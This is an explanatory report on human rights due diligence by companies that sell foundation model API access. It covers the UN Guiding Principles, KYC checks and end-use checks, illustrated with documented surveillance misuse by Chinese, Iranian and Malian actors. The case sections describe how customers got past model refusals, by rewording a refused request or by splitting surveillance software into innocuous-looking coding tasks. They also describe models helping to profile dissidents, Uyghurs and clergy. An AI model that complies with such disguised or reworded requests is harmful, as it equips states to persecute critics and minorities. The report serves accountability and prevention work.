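# Human rights due diligence on the customers of foundation model APIs

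## What is human rights due diligence, and who are the customers of a model API?

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process in which a company assesses how its business may harm people's rights, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them. The idea comes from a 2011 United Nations standard. Much of the early practice concerned mines, factories and suppliers, but a company can also apply the process to its customers. The customers of a company that sells access to a foundation model (a large AI model trained on broad data that has many uses) include software firms, banks, hospitals and government agencies. Many of them build the model into products or services that other people will use.

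### How API access works

A business that wants a foundation model inside its own software usually reaches it through an application programming interface, or API, which lets the software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. The API customer is whoever holds the account with the provider. To open an account, the customer accepts the provider's terms and gives a means of payment. It then creates a key, a long secret string of characters, and puts it into its software. Whenever the software needs the model, it sends a request containing the key, the name of a model and some text, such as a contract with instructions on how to summarise it. The provider's servers check the key, run the model, send back a reply and add a small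 charge to the account. All of this can happen without any employee of the provider knowing about it.

The provider may keep a log of the exchange, and how much it keeps depends on the contract. Under the standard terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes requests and replies within 30 days, except where it needs them to meet legal duties or enforce its usage policy (the contractual rules on what customers may not do with its models). Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not store a request or a reply once it has answered. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automatic filters that scan traffic for misuse, and under the terms in its *API and data retention* it may hold flagged exchanges for up to two years.

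In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of data storage for its most capable models, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a reason directly relevant to due diligence, which is that some misuse, such as an espionage campaign, becomes visible only when software can compare many requests. Many customers in regulated industries found the storage hard to accept, and in September Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative. Eligible customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the data, but the warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at the data. (OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to the technology news site The Stack.) This design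 is sensible for a bank that worries about stolen passwords, but if the customer itself is misusing the model, the warnings go to the organization responsible for the misuse.

The provider can cut a customer off regardless of what the log contains. The model stays on the provider's servers, so once the provider disables a customer's key, the next request fails. The provider can also block access to only some models. For example, an organisation without the required storage settings gets an error when it calls Claude Fable 5, but its requests to older models still go through.

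API access differs from other common ways of supplying technology because the provider could refuse each new request. A company that ships a finished product, such as a camera or a program on a disk, mostly loses track of it after delivery and can then withhold only repairs, updates and support. A company that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may never learn who took it and has no account to close. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that writes economic standards, warns in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* of February 2026 that licence terms may be difficult to enforce on fully downloadable systems. It also counts running servers among the services that a seller can restrict after the sale to gain leverage, which is the ability to change the conduct of a business partner that causes harm.

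A model API provider has more chances to notice harm than a camera maker does, and more means to stop it. But those chances are limited, because the text of a request may not show who is asking or what they will do with the output. An aid agency and a secret police force could send the same request to translate a batch of private messages.

### From the provider to the person affected

The API customer is often only the first buyer. *Human Rights Across the GenAI Value Chain* (2025), a presentation by the nonprofit consultancy BSR, gives an example. "AI Lab X" trains a model and offers it through an API. "SoftCo" builds an app on the model that turns recorded speech into written summaries. "Z Corp" buys the app and trains its employees to use it in meetings.

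Real chains often also include a reseller, such as a cloud platform, that sells access to the provider's model to its own customers. The chain also extends beyond the employees, because the app processes the words of everyone in the meeting. A client or union representative whose remarks it summarises may have no contract with any of these companies. BSR's *Human Rights Assessment of the Software-as-a-Service Sector* (2022), a study of business software that customers use online, already counted such non-users among the people affected. For example, if a clinic uses rented software to manage patient relations, its patients have a stake in how that software works.

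| Party | In the example | What it can see of the next party |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | AI Lab X | In a direct sale, SoftCo's account and any stored requests; through some resellers, no stored requests at all |
| Reseller | A cloud platform | SoftCo's account, its payments and, on some platforms, its stored requests |
| Software developer | SoftCo | Z Corp's contract, and its use of the app as far as SoftCo's own privacy terms allow |
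| Deploying organisation | Z Corp | Which employees use the app, and for what work |
| End user | An employee of Z Corp | The people whose words go into the app |
| Affected person | A client in the meeting | Often nothing, including which model is at work |

When a customer buys access to a model through a reseller, the company named on the invoice may not be the one that holds the data. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's models in two ways. On "Claude Platform on AWS", Anthropic handles the data on the same terms as in a direct sale. On "Amazon Bedrock", Amazon handles it, and any stored requests stay in Amazon's environment. Google Cloud offers a similar pair. A customer using the same model for the same purpose can therefore leave its requests with either the model's maker or another company, depending on which product it picked.

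To learn who its API customers serve, a provider depends on what those customers choose to tell it. Anthropic's *User Profiles* are records in which an API customer can register its end customers, including companies to which it resells access. The API customer can then attach an identifier to each request. A provider could in principle learn from such records that one account serves four hundred organisations. But Anthropic does not verify the details, and its documentation lists the end customer's real name as optional, so an API customer with something to hide can leave it blank.

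BSR's 2022 study, which drew on work with seven sellers of online business software, gave three reasons why these sellers see little of how their software is used. They are far removed from the end use, many customers buy through resellers or sign up by themselves, and the software is designed to give customers the privacy they want. All three reasons also apply to model APIs, but a request to a model usually includes instructions in ordinary language, which can reveal a purpose that a database entry would not.

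In *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), the consultancy BSR concludes that the companies nearest to the use of a model may be better placed to spot harm, but that many of them are small and lack the money or technical skill to deal with it. BSR also doubts that the developers of a foundation model can prevent every risk at the model level, because its uses are probably still undecided when they build it. This concern weakens once sales begin, because the provider then has named customer accounts and receives real requests. The OECD lists foundation models among the possible "control points" of the AI trade, where a few companies deal with very many others, so checks on those few save everyone else some work.

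### The four steps

Principle 17 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) defines human rights due diligence as a process with four steps, and most later guidance follows this definition. The steps are easiest to see in an example. Suppose an API customer wants to build a tool that ranks job applicants.

The provider first assesses what harm might follow. The UN says the aim is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people", so a general statement that AI can discriminate would not be enough. The provider would work out which applicants the tool might wrongly reject, and consult them or someone who can speak for them. It should do this before taking on the customer and repeat it periodically, because customers change what they do. Next, someone with the authority and budget to act on the findings decides how to respond, which might mean requiring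 human review of every rejection, switching off certain features, or refusing the sale. How much a company has to do depends on how closely it is involved in the harm and how much leverage it has.

The company then tracks whether the action worked, using figures (such as the difference in rejection rates between groups) and feedback from people inside and outside the company, including applicants. The last step is communication. The company should be ready to explain its actions when affected people raise concerns, and should report formally if its operations risk severe harm. The OECD lists six measures instead of four because it includes a policy commitment at the start and remedy for people harmed at the end. The UN text also includes both, but alongside due diligence rather than within it.

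A company with too many business relationships to examine may identify the areas where the risk to people is greatest and start there, so a provider is not expected to go through all this for every account. The OECD applies the same rule to general-purpose AI, where a company may be linked to harm through hundreds or thousands of business relationships.

Ordinary risk management looks similar to human rights due diligence on paper and often involves the same staff, but it focuses on risks to the organisation, usually lost money, lost customers and lawsuits. ISO 31000, the international standard, defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk" (quoted by the OECD). The United Nations allows a company to run human rights due diligence inside its risk management system, provided that the system also covers risks to the people whose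 rights are at stake.

Losing a customer who spends forty dollars a month would barely affect the provider's revenue, and if the customer is discreet, the risk to the provider's reputation is also small. But if that customer uses the model to pick out government critics from a leaked membership list, the harm to those critics may be grave and permanent. Under the UN text, severity depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to remedy, regardless of the size of the account.

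### Three frameworks for checking a customer

The UN Guiding Principles are the broadest of three existing models for human rights due diligence. Ruggie (2011), *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, came out of six years' work as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, and the Human Rights Council endorsed the text that June. It covers the duty of states to protect human rights, the responsibility of companies to respect them, and victims' access to a remedy. A company that follows it has to work out whether its business, including its customers, harms people's rights, and what to do if it does. No court or agency enforces the Principles as such, and they create no new obligations in international law. The Council set up a yearly forum and appointed five independent experts to promote them. The closest thing to a complaints process is in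 the OECD system, whose guidelines for multinational companies are also voluntary. Anyone can bring a case against a company to a National Contact Point, which offers mediation and issues a final statement.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. In 1970 the United States began requiring banks to keep records that would help investigators trace criminal money. In 1989 the G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards most countries now write into law. A bank must verify a customer's identity, find the people who own or control a corporate customer, rate the risk, and watch for transactions that do not fit the customer's profile. High-risk customers get closer checks, called enhanced due diligence. The checks are meant to establish whether the customer is who it claims to be and whether its money is linked to crime. Financial regulators and prosecutors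 enforce the rules. In 2012, for example, HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion after its weak controls had let Mexican drug cartels launder money.

End-use checks are meant to establish who will use an exported item, where and for what. Governments attach them to export licences for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses, to stop a buyer from passing a shipment on to someone the exporting country would have refused. Before delivery, the buyer often signs a certificate giving this information. Afterwards, officials may visit to check that the item is where it should be, as the US State Department has done since 1990 under its Blue Lantern programme. The exporting state enforces the system. It can refuse the licence, and an exporter who evades the rules can go to prison.

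Suppose the interior ministry of a repressive state applies for an API account to "improve public services". Unless sanctions cover the ministry, a KYC check would probably find nothing wrong, since the ministry is a real institution funded by the treasury. An end-use check is more informative because it asks which department will send the requests and why, although an inspector cannot examine the model's replies as they would physical goods. Human rights due diligence starts with the people the ministry might ask the model about, and the provider must then decide how to protect them. This is the most demanding of the three inquiries and has the weakest enforcement. The OECD treats the two older methods as possible tools for human rights due diligence, suggesting that AI companies consider collecting KYC information and that they flag high-risk sales through their existing procedures for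 export controls and sanctions.

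## How has bought model access been used to violate human rights?

Most of the documented cases concern surveillance. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) describes the most detailed ones, ten surveillance cases that the company found and shut down that year. The customers included Chinese and Iranian security units, contractors who seem to have worked for such units, a consultant to Mali's intelligence service and a company that sells surveillance software. OpenAI has reported similar but smaller cases since February 2025.

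Few of these customers clearly used an API. The Malian consultant had a Claude subscription, one Iranian group used free accounts, and almost all the accounts in OpenAI's reports were ordinary ChatGPT ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an exception, which involved fraud rather than surveillance. OpenAI banned an API customer and a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very probably in Cambodia, that ran a romance scam on Indonesian men. The scammers used the API to automate part of the conversation and were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The surveillance cases are still a fair guide for anyone who sells API access, because an API customer can send the same kinds of request and automate them more easily.

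### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the two companies. Only they hold the logs, so outsiders cannot check how the investigators interpreted them. The companies can also report only what they detected. An unknown number of customers may have escaped notice because they worded their requests carefully or had contracts that prevented the requests from being stored.

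The companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) presents the company's bans as part of its support for "democratic AI" and describes the findings as "a limited snapshot". None of Anthropic's ten cases involves a government agency in the United States or Europe. Perhaps no such agency misused Claude in this way, or perhaps investigators look harder at accounts from countries where Anthropic does not sell, such as China and Iran.

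The evidence is also limited because the investigators see requests and replies but seldom what happened afterwards. They can show that a police unit asked for someone's profile, for example, but not whether officers then questioned that person. The customer's identity is often uncertain too, and in several cases Anthropic rates its confidence in its conclusion as low, medium or high, as intelligence agencies do.

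The cases fall into four groups by type of customer. In some cases, the customer used the model to build a surveillance tool, and in others to read material about people and pick out targets. The customer groups overlap because a police officer who opens a private account looks like any other individual.

| Customer | Building a tool | Analysing people |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | A phone interception platform for Mali's intelligence service | Profiles of Uyghurs in Syria; daily briefings on dissidents for Chinese officials |
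| Commercial vendor | A platform that sorts social media users by their politics | Trial runs of that platform on batches of posts |
| State body | A browser extension that collects the identities of Iranians | Dossiers on religious leaders; details of protest routes abroad |
| Lone individual | A proposal for tracking Uyghur travellers | A list of ten Chinese citizens for the police to "control" |

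### A consultant in Mali

In the case with the widest reach, a customer used a single Claude subscription to design and write most of the software for "Lakana 360", a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. The customer was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, who worked with the state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État.

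The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person by voice after they switch SIM cards. It flags people who use encryption or a VPN (a service that disguises where an internet connection comes from), and it infers who may be meeting in secret. Its users can keep watch lists tied to particular places and match a person against the national biometric register.

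Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, and Anthropic concluded that the consultant designed the platform to get around this requirement. One component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. At the operator's request, the component's warrant check is off by default, and the platform keeps the data indefinitely. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented how Malian security services detain and abduct opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society groups, so such a dossier could put its subject in serious danger.

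Claude helped with software engineering but did not analyse the dossiers, so many of the consultant's requests would have resembled a telecoms engineer's daily work. Anthropic mentions no refusals. The finished platform uses a different language model, which runs on the agency's own premises, so when Anthropic banned the account, the consultant lost Claude's help with further design work but the platform kept running.

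If Anthropic had asked this customer for a passport and a bank card at sign-up, both would probably have been genuine, and Anthropic would have found a software consultant in Bamako. Asking about clients might have achieved more. Working for one's own government is legal, so the consultant might have answered honestly, and any provider that hears "state intelligence service" should ask what the software is for. But a consultant can also take on such a client a year after opening the account. The clearest warning came later, in the requests themselves, because few legitimate projects need an interception system with its warrant check switched off.

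### Contractors for Chinese officials

Other contractors used the model to study people directly. One customer, working in Chinese, used Claude to track Uyghurs in Syria. (The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China.) The customer mainly targeted Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army in units that China designates as terrorist. It had already used other software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured profiles that noted who was short of money, separated from family or losing faith in the cause. The customer also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that pressuring people through those relatives works only with the help of security services inside China.

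The customer then tried to recruit informants who might have access to the Uyghur units, and offered some of them money. The customer knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. In the role of an expert adviser, Claude also checked whether the deception was convincing. The customer also planned to silence Uyghur journalists abroad with networks of automated accounts and mass complaints to social media platforms. Claude declined several requests, including some for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas, but it helped at every stage of the recruitment.

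Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the customer was a contractor rather than a state security body. The customer also drafted bids and brochures for surveillance platforms, aimed at Chinese government clients, which is one reason to think it was a contractor. Anthropic banned the accounts and now watches for the customer's return.

In another case, a customer used Claude to brief officials daily on foreign news. Anthropic attributes the operation to a government contractor with medium confidence. The customer told Claude to play a senior analyst "serving the government of the People’s Republic of China". Claude scored 15 to 30 or more foreign articles a day for political sensitivity and wrote restricted briefings that listed dissidents, student and labour activists, religious groups and ethnic minorities as threats to stability. Some briefings recommended action that only a state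 could take. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case either. It banned the accounts, along with a second group that it tied to the same customer with high confidence.

OpenAI had encountered a similar business more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and to debug what appeared to be its code. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm those claims. The code most often referred to a version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models. Banning the accounts therefore stopped them from using ChatGPT to write pitches and debug code, but it could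 not shut down the tool.

A sign-up check could at least have shown where customers like these were located, if it had relied on documents and not on the customer's internet address. Anthropic does not allow access from China, so a verified Chinese address would have been grounds for refusal without any human rights review. For a contractor in a country where the provider does sell, the same check would show a registered business with a bland description, such as data services. The provider would not normally see the contracts that name the contractor's clients. Searching past government tenders for the company's name might help, if the company gave its real name.

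### A company that sells surveillance

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform. Anthropic concluded that the user was, or worked for, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean seller of intelligence software. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time, and Claude returned each author's probable location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each. The platform sorted people in Iran and the Gulf region into six groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural) and separated government supporters from opponents. It then produced briefings in formal Arabic, which suggests the intended buyers were in the Gulf.

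Claude also wrote posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic found more than 255 fake accounts in preparation. They might have been meant for uses that S2T had advertised in a brochure, which Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, found in leaked Colombian military files and reported on in February 2023. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect lists of members and lead to attacks on the members' phones. Anthropic could not confirm that S2T took these steps with the new platform.

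This is one of the better-supported attributions, because the brochure matches what Anthropic saw and came from an unrelated source. The ban came while the platform was still in a pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the more intrusive parts against real people. Anthropic passed identifying details to partners who track the surveillance trade, but S2T could still finish the work with another provider or an open-weight model.

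A sign-up check was most likely to work in this case. Anyone who searched for S2T's name in 2026 could have found a three-year-old investigation into its products, and a provider could have refused the account on that basis alone. However, Anthropic does not say what name the account was under, and it found that the user was building systems under several brands. A provider that checks only the brand on the application might find a company with no history, so it would also need to find out who owns the company.

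### Police and security services

The two Iranian units in Anthropic's report ran 16 accounts. Anthropic has high confidence that both were affiliated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces, partly because they responded to instructions from senior officials. One unit had seven departments and offices across the provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, and the analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. It also had Claude build a new web interface for "Arman", a case management system that both units added data to. A person's file in Arman holds their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab marked "action".

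The other unit, based in the city of Qom, relied on Claude for software engineering. Its main product was a Firefox extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media users in bulk. The unit also built tools to identify people from their messaging accounts or phone numbers. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it carried out many of the requests for surveillance software. Anthropic banned all 16 accounts, but other operators were already using the unit's tools to profile Iranians, and the bans did not disable those tools.

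The Chinese state bodies mostly used Claude for analysis. One operator, apparently at an intelligence desk for religious affairs, had it write dossiers on Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has outlawed. Each dossier had a section for "grab handles", meaning anything officials could use to pressure the person. Anthropic does not mention Claude refusing any of these requests. According to Anthropic, a unit that once needed many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic attributes the activity to the Chinese state based on the choice of targets, the style of the documents and one user's remark about being an information security officer for the state.

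A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, to set up an automated system that searched a government surveillance database and sent supervisors a daily report on politically sensitive incidents. The system also followed accounts including "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which is run from abroad and shares footage of protests in China.

A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on activists overseas, and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. The bureau asked Claude for the start, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for venue details for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Gathering such information is preparation for transnational repression, in which a government tries to silence critics who live abroad. Anthropic does not say whether anyone in Vancouver or Turkey came to harm, but admits that in one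 of these linked cases Claude complied "across many sessions without intervention".

OpenAI's largest case shows that one account may matter little to a state. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a ban on a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person later had it edit progress reports, which indicated that colleagues had gone ahead with the campaign without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much wider effort against critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines. The television station KEYT reported that, in one instance, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law.

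OpenAI found online activity that matched both the targets' experiences and some of the tactics in these reports. The *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a response that sides with overseas dissidents, names Teacher Li among those who had faced such attacks for years.

Officials of a state that providers serve can also misuse a model. Anthropic removed an account that it linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The account's user, apparently one person, ran an influence campaign that included files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on prominent journalists, and on UN Special Rapporteurs (independent human rights experts) who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm that the files reached the senior officials the user had prepared them for.

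None of these units seems to have applied for an account as itself, although a state body is in principle the easiest customer to recognise because it has a name, an address and a public function. At least some of the Chinese users connected through a VPN to get past the block on their country, and the Iranian units were breaking the same regional rules. An identity document check would have been harder to evade than the block on internet addresses. But someone in the unit with a foreign passport, or a relative abroad, could still have passed, and the provider would have learned only that person's name.

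### People with ordinary accounts

Some of the most direct requests came from users who were, or appeared to be, individuals. A student at a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the request was reworded, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and sorted them by the action police should take, such as stopping them from filing a petition, summoning them for a coercive talk or watching their movements. Anthropic linked the student to the cyber police unit but does not say whether the police acted on the list.

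In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a system that would warn about Uyghur travellers by comparing transport bookings with police records. The user asked only for the proposal, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built the system. Two other users asked who funded a critical account on X and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT found only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI thought these cases looked like individual use of ChatGPT rather than adoption by institutions.

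The latest surveillance-related ban that OpenAI has described dates from June 2026. In OpenAI's *Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the company tells of accounts, probably in China, whose vocabulary resembled that of the public security system. Most of their work was propaganda, but they also asked for the concept of a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, and no ideas on how to collect it. OpenAI could not establish who employed them. (Its next threat report, in October, dealt with Russian and Iranian influence campaigns.)

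For such people, a sign-up check would show a name, a phone number and perhaps a bank card. Even a passport does not list an employer. Demanding proof of employment from every subscriber would burden millions of people to find a few police officers, who could leave the job out anyway. In one of Anthropic's Iranian cases there was even less to check, because the user spread the work over free accounts in 16 separate one-person organisations. The user built spying software aimed at people inside Iran.

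### What refusals and bans could stop

Claude turned down the Iranian units' explicit profiling requests but wrote much of their software. This is probably because a request to profile a dissident usually includes the victim's name, and often the purpose, while a request to repair a database query doesn't have to include either. The Iranian user with the free accounts exploited the same weakness. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it was less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development.

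Models did not reliably refuse requests for analysis either, as the police student found. But a customer who relies on a model for analysis has to submit new material each day, which gives the provider more chances to notice the abuse and lets a ban interrupt the work. The religious affairs desk would have needed another model or new accounts before it could produce its next batch of dossiers. That might not have taken long, because some of these customers already ran their own models.

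When a customer uses a model to build a tool, the provider has to act before the tool is finished. Anthropic intervened against S2T's platform during the pilot, but it intervened against the Malian consultant after the intelligence service had installed Lakana 360 on its own servers, where no provider could disable it.

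## What do the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company that sells model access?

What a provider should do about a customer's misconduct depends mainly on the provider's own part in it. Principle 13 distinguishes between causing harm to people's rights, contributing to it through the company's own activities, and being directly linked to it when a business relationship connects the harm to the company's products or services. A provider that contributes to harm should help to put it right, but one that is only linked to it has no such duty, even if the harm is just as severe.

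| Involvement | Invented example | What the provider should do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | The provider accidentally publishes medical records that a hospital sent to its API | Stop the harm, or prevent it if it has not happened yet | Provide it, or cooperate in providing it |
| Contributes | The provider adapts a model so that police can pick out peaceful protesters for arrest | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible | Provide it, or cooperate in providing it |
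| Directly linked | A customer builds the same tool with standard access, and the provider does not know | Seek to prevent or reduce the harm, with the response depending on its leverage and the severity of the abuse | No duty to provide it, though the provider may take part |

In the commentary on Principle 13, Ruggie counts omissions among a company's activities, so a provider can contribute to harm by failing to act. Business relationships also extend along the whole value chain, so a provider can be linked to what a small software firm's customers do even if it has never dealt with them.

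### The police contractor

Suppose a software contractor opens an API account and describes its business as document processing for public bodies. Its main client is a city police force. The contractor builds a tool that reads social media posts, works out who is organising protests against the mayor and gives officers a list of names. Officers detain eleven people on the list, none of whom has broken the law.

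In the mildest version of this story, the contractor uses a standard model on standard terms, and the provider doesn't know what the tool does. The detentions are directly linked to the provider's service. Once the provider finds out, it should use its leverage, for example by demanding that the contractor remove the feature and blocking the contractor's requests if it refuses. The provider owes the eleven people no remedy, but it could still help them, perhaps by preserving records that their lawyers need.

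Now suppose that a local lawyers' association sends the provider screenshots of the tool and statements from three of the people detained. An employee opens a ticket, but the sales team is about to renew the contract and nobody replies. Two months later, the police use the tool to detain six more people. Shift's *Business Model Red Flags* (2026), guidance from a nonprofit that specialises in the UN Guiding Principles, says that a company may be contributing to harm if it knows that a commercial customer is misusing its product, or knows of the risk, and does nothing. The case for remedy is therefore strongest for the six people detained after the provider received the evidence. If the provider had investigated at once and suspended the account, it would probably have remained only linked to the harm.

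In the most serious version, the provider sends two engineers to help the police get better results. The engineers train the model further on old police files so that it can rate how likely a person is to organise a protest. The police still cause the detentions, but the provider now contributes to them through its own work. It should stop that work, withdraw the adapted model and press the contractor to abandon the rest of the tool. It should also help remedy the harm, which under the Principles can include apologies, compensation and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. If the engineers had no right to use the files, the provider has caused a separate harm to the privacy of everyone in them.

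Due diligence could have changed what happened at several points. Under Principle 17, it should begin as early as possible, because the terms of a contract can already raise or lower the risk. The provider could have required the contractor to name the agencies it serves and to report new ones. Principle 18 calls for a new assessment when conditions change, such as when protests begin in the city or the provider launches a more capable model. Under Principle 20, the provider should track the results, which it could do by checking with the lawyers' association whether the detentions had stopped. Principle 21 requires it to communicate without endangering anyone, so it might announce that it had suspended a police contractor without naming the people who complained.

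Remedy is difficult in practice because the people detained may never learn which model the contractor used. Under Principle 29, a company should offer or join a complaints process that affected people can use directly, which would have to include people who have no account with the provider. But the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) points out that remedy relies on transparency, and that people who do not know an AI system is in use will struggle to understand how it affects their rights.

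### Where linkage becomes contribution

The 2011 text gives no test for telling contribution from linkage, and companies have an interest in where the line falls. In 2017 the Thun Group, an association of large banks, argued that banks do not generally contribute to harm their clients cause, because that harm does not arise from the banks' own activities. The Principles' author publicly disagreed, describing contribution and linkage as two ends of a continuum. Where a company falls on that continuum depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known about it, and how well it responded.

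The UN human rights office (OHCHR) has taken a similar position on technology. Its B-Tech project applies the Principles to technology companies, including to "end use", meaning what people do with a product after the sale. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2020) states that a company can contribute to harm even when a third party does the harm with its product. B-Tech counts design, promotion, deployment, selling and licensing among the company's own activities, and a 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council uses almost the same list. On this reading, a provider cannot excuse itself by saying that it only sold access.

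Even if selling is an activity, a sale does not seem to count as a contribution just because the product later does harm. If it did, linkage would hardly exist as a separate category, and Principle 13 plainly treats it as one. Commentators differ over what more is needed. Shift says a company may contribute if it "knew or should have known" that a government was likely to use the product against people's rights and sold it anyway. Its example is a company that uses a shell company to hide its sales of surveillance technology to repressive governments. That company knows what it is doing, but it is less clear how to treat a provider that never asked a police contractor any questions.

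Criminal law generally sets a higher standard. According to Ruggie, most international case law on aiding and abetting requires that a company knowingly gave practical assistance that had a substantial effect on the crime. Under Shift's test, a careless provider could owe remedy to the people detained even if its conduct fell far short of criminal liability.

Foundation models raise a problem that the 2011 text does not address. Claude wrote most of the code for Lakana 360, the Malian interception platform, though nobody at Anthropic is known to have written any. If Anthropic's engineers had done the same work, the case would resemble the most serious version of the police example. Unlike a compiler's maker, Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers and can train it to refuse tasks, which weakens the possible defence that the consultant directed everything and Claude was only a tool. B-Tech's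 list includes design and deployment, which supports treating at least some of a model's work as the provider's own activity. The argument for doing so is stronger when a request openly describes a surveillance system with its warrant check switched off than when a customer asks for help with a slow database.

### Leverage and exit

Under Principle 19, a company that has leverage should use it. A company that lacks leverage should try to gain it, for instance by offering training or incentives or by working with others. If a contractor can take its business to another provider, joint action may achieve more than a ban by one company. A company that cannot gain enough leverage should consider ending the relationship, but should first assess whether doing so would harm people.

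For example, the police contractor might also use its account to translate emergency calls. If the provider disabled the account without warning, people who do not speak the local language might be unable to get an ambulance. The provider could instead block the protest tool immediately and give the contractor a few weeks to find another translation service. To do this, the provider would need separate keys or some other way to tell the two uses apart.

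Microsoft chose a partial exit of this kind in 2025. According to Shift, journalists alleged that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Microsoft's cloud to store and process large volumes of intercepted Palestinian communications. Microsoft said it had been unaware of this and launched an external review. The company concluded that some of the use broke its terms, and it disabled specific cloud and AI services that the unit relied on. If Microsoft could not reasonably have known earlier, its involvement up to that point looks like linkage. If it had ignored the journalists, it would have had a much harder time arguing that it was not contributing.

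The Principles recognise that a relationship is harder to end when it is "crucial" to the company. Ruggie's example is a partner that supplies an essential product or service with no reasonable alternative source. Most API customers supply only money, so a provider would struggle to justify keeping an abusive customer on this ground, however large the account. The cloud platform that supplies the provider's computing power, and perhaps resells its models, is much more likely to qualify. Even when a relationship is crucial, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences.

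Resellers need separate attention because they may be the only companies that know the buyer. UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) advises companies that distribute technology to assess how it may affect end users and to reduce the risks. Hewlett Packard Enterprise paid BSR to write more detailed guidance. CSR.dk's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* explains that sellers that cannot see who buys their products need their sales partners to address the risks of end use too.

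In 2016, the drug maker Pfizer tried to keep its drugs out of executions by selling the relevant ones only to selected wholesalers, who had to certify that they would not resell them to US corrections departments. A model provider could similarly require a cloud platform to promise not to resell access for police surveillance. That promise would be harder to keep, because the platform may see only that its customer is a software company, whereas a wholesaler can recognise a prison from the delivery address.

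### Dividing responsibility along the chain

With so many companies involved, each can claim that due diligence is another's job. BSR divides the generative AI value chain into suppliers, foundation model developers, downstream developers, deployers and individual users. In the earlier example of the meeting app, AI Lab X develops the foundation model, SoftCo is a downstream developer and Z Corp is a deployer. But some companies have several roles, and BSR counts OpenAI as a supplier, a developer and a deployer. Such a company should use what it learns in one role to inform its due diligence in the others. For example, a provider that has caught police officers misusing its own chatbot should foresee the same misuse through its API.

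The OECD uses three broader groups, and its guidance asks different things of each:

- **Suppliers of inputs** provide data, money or computing power. They should find out which of their business partners develop AI, and what kinds of system these partners are building.
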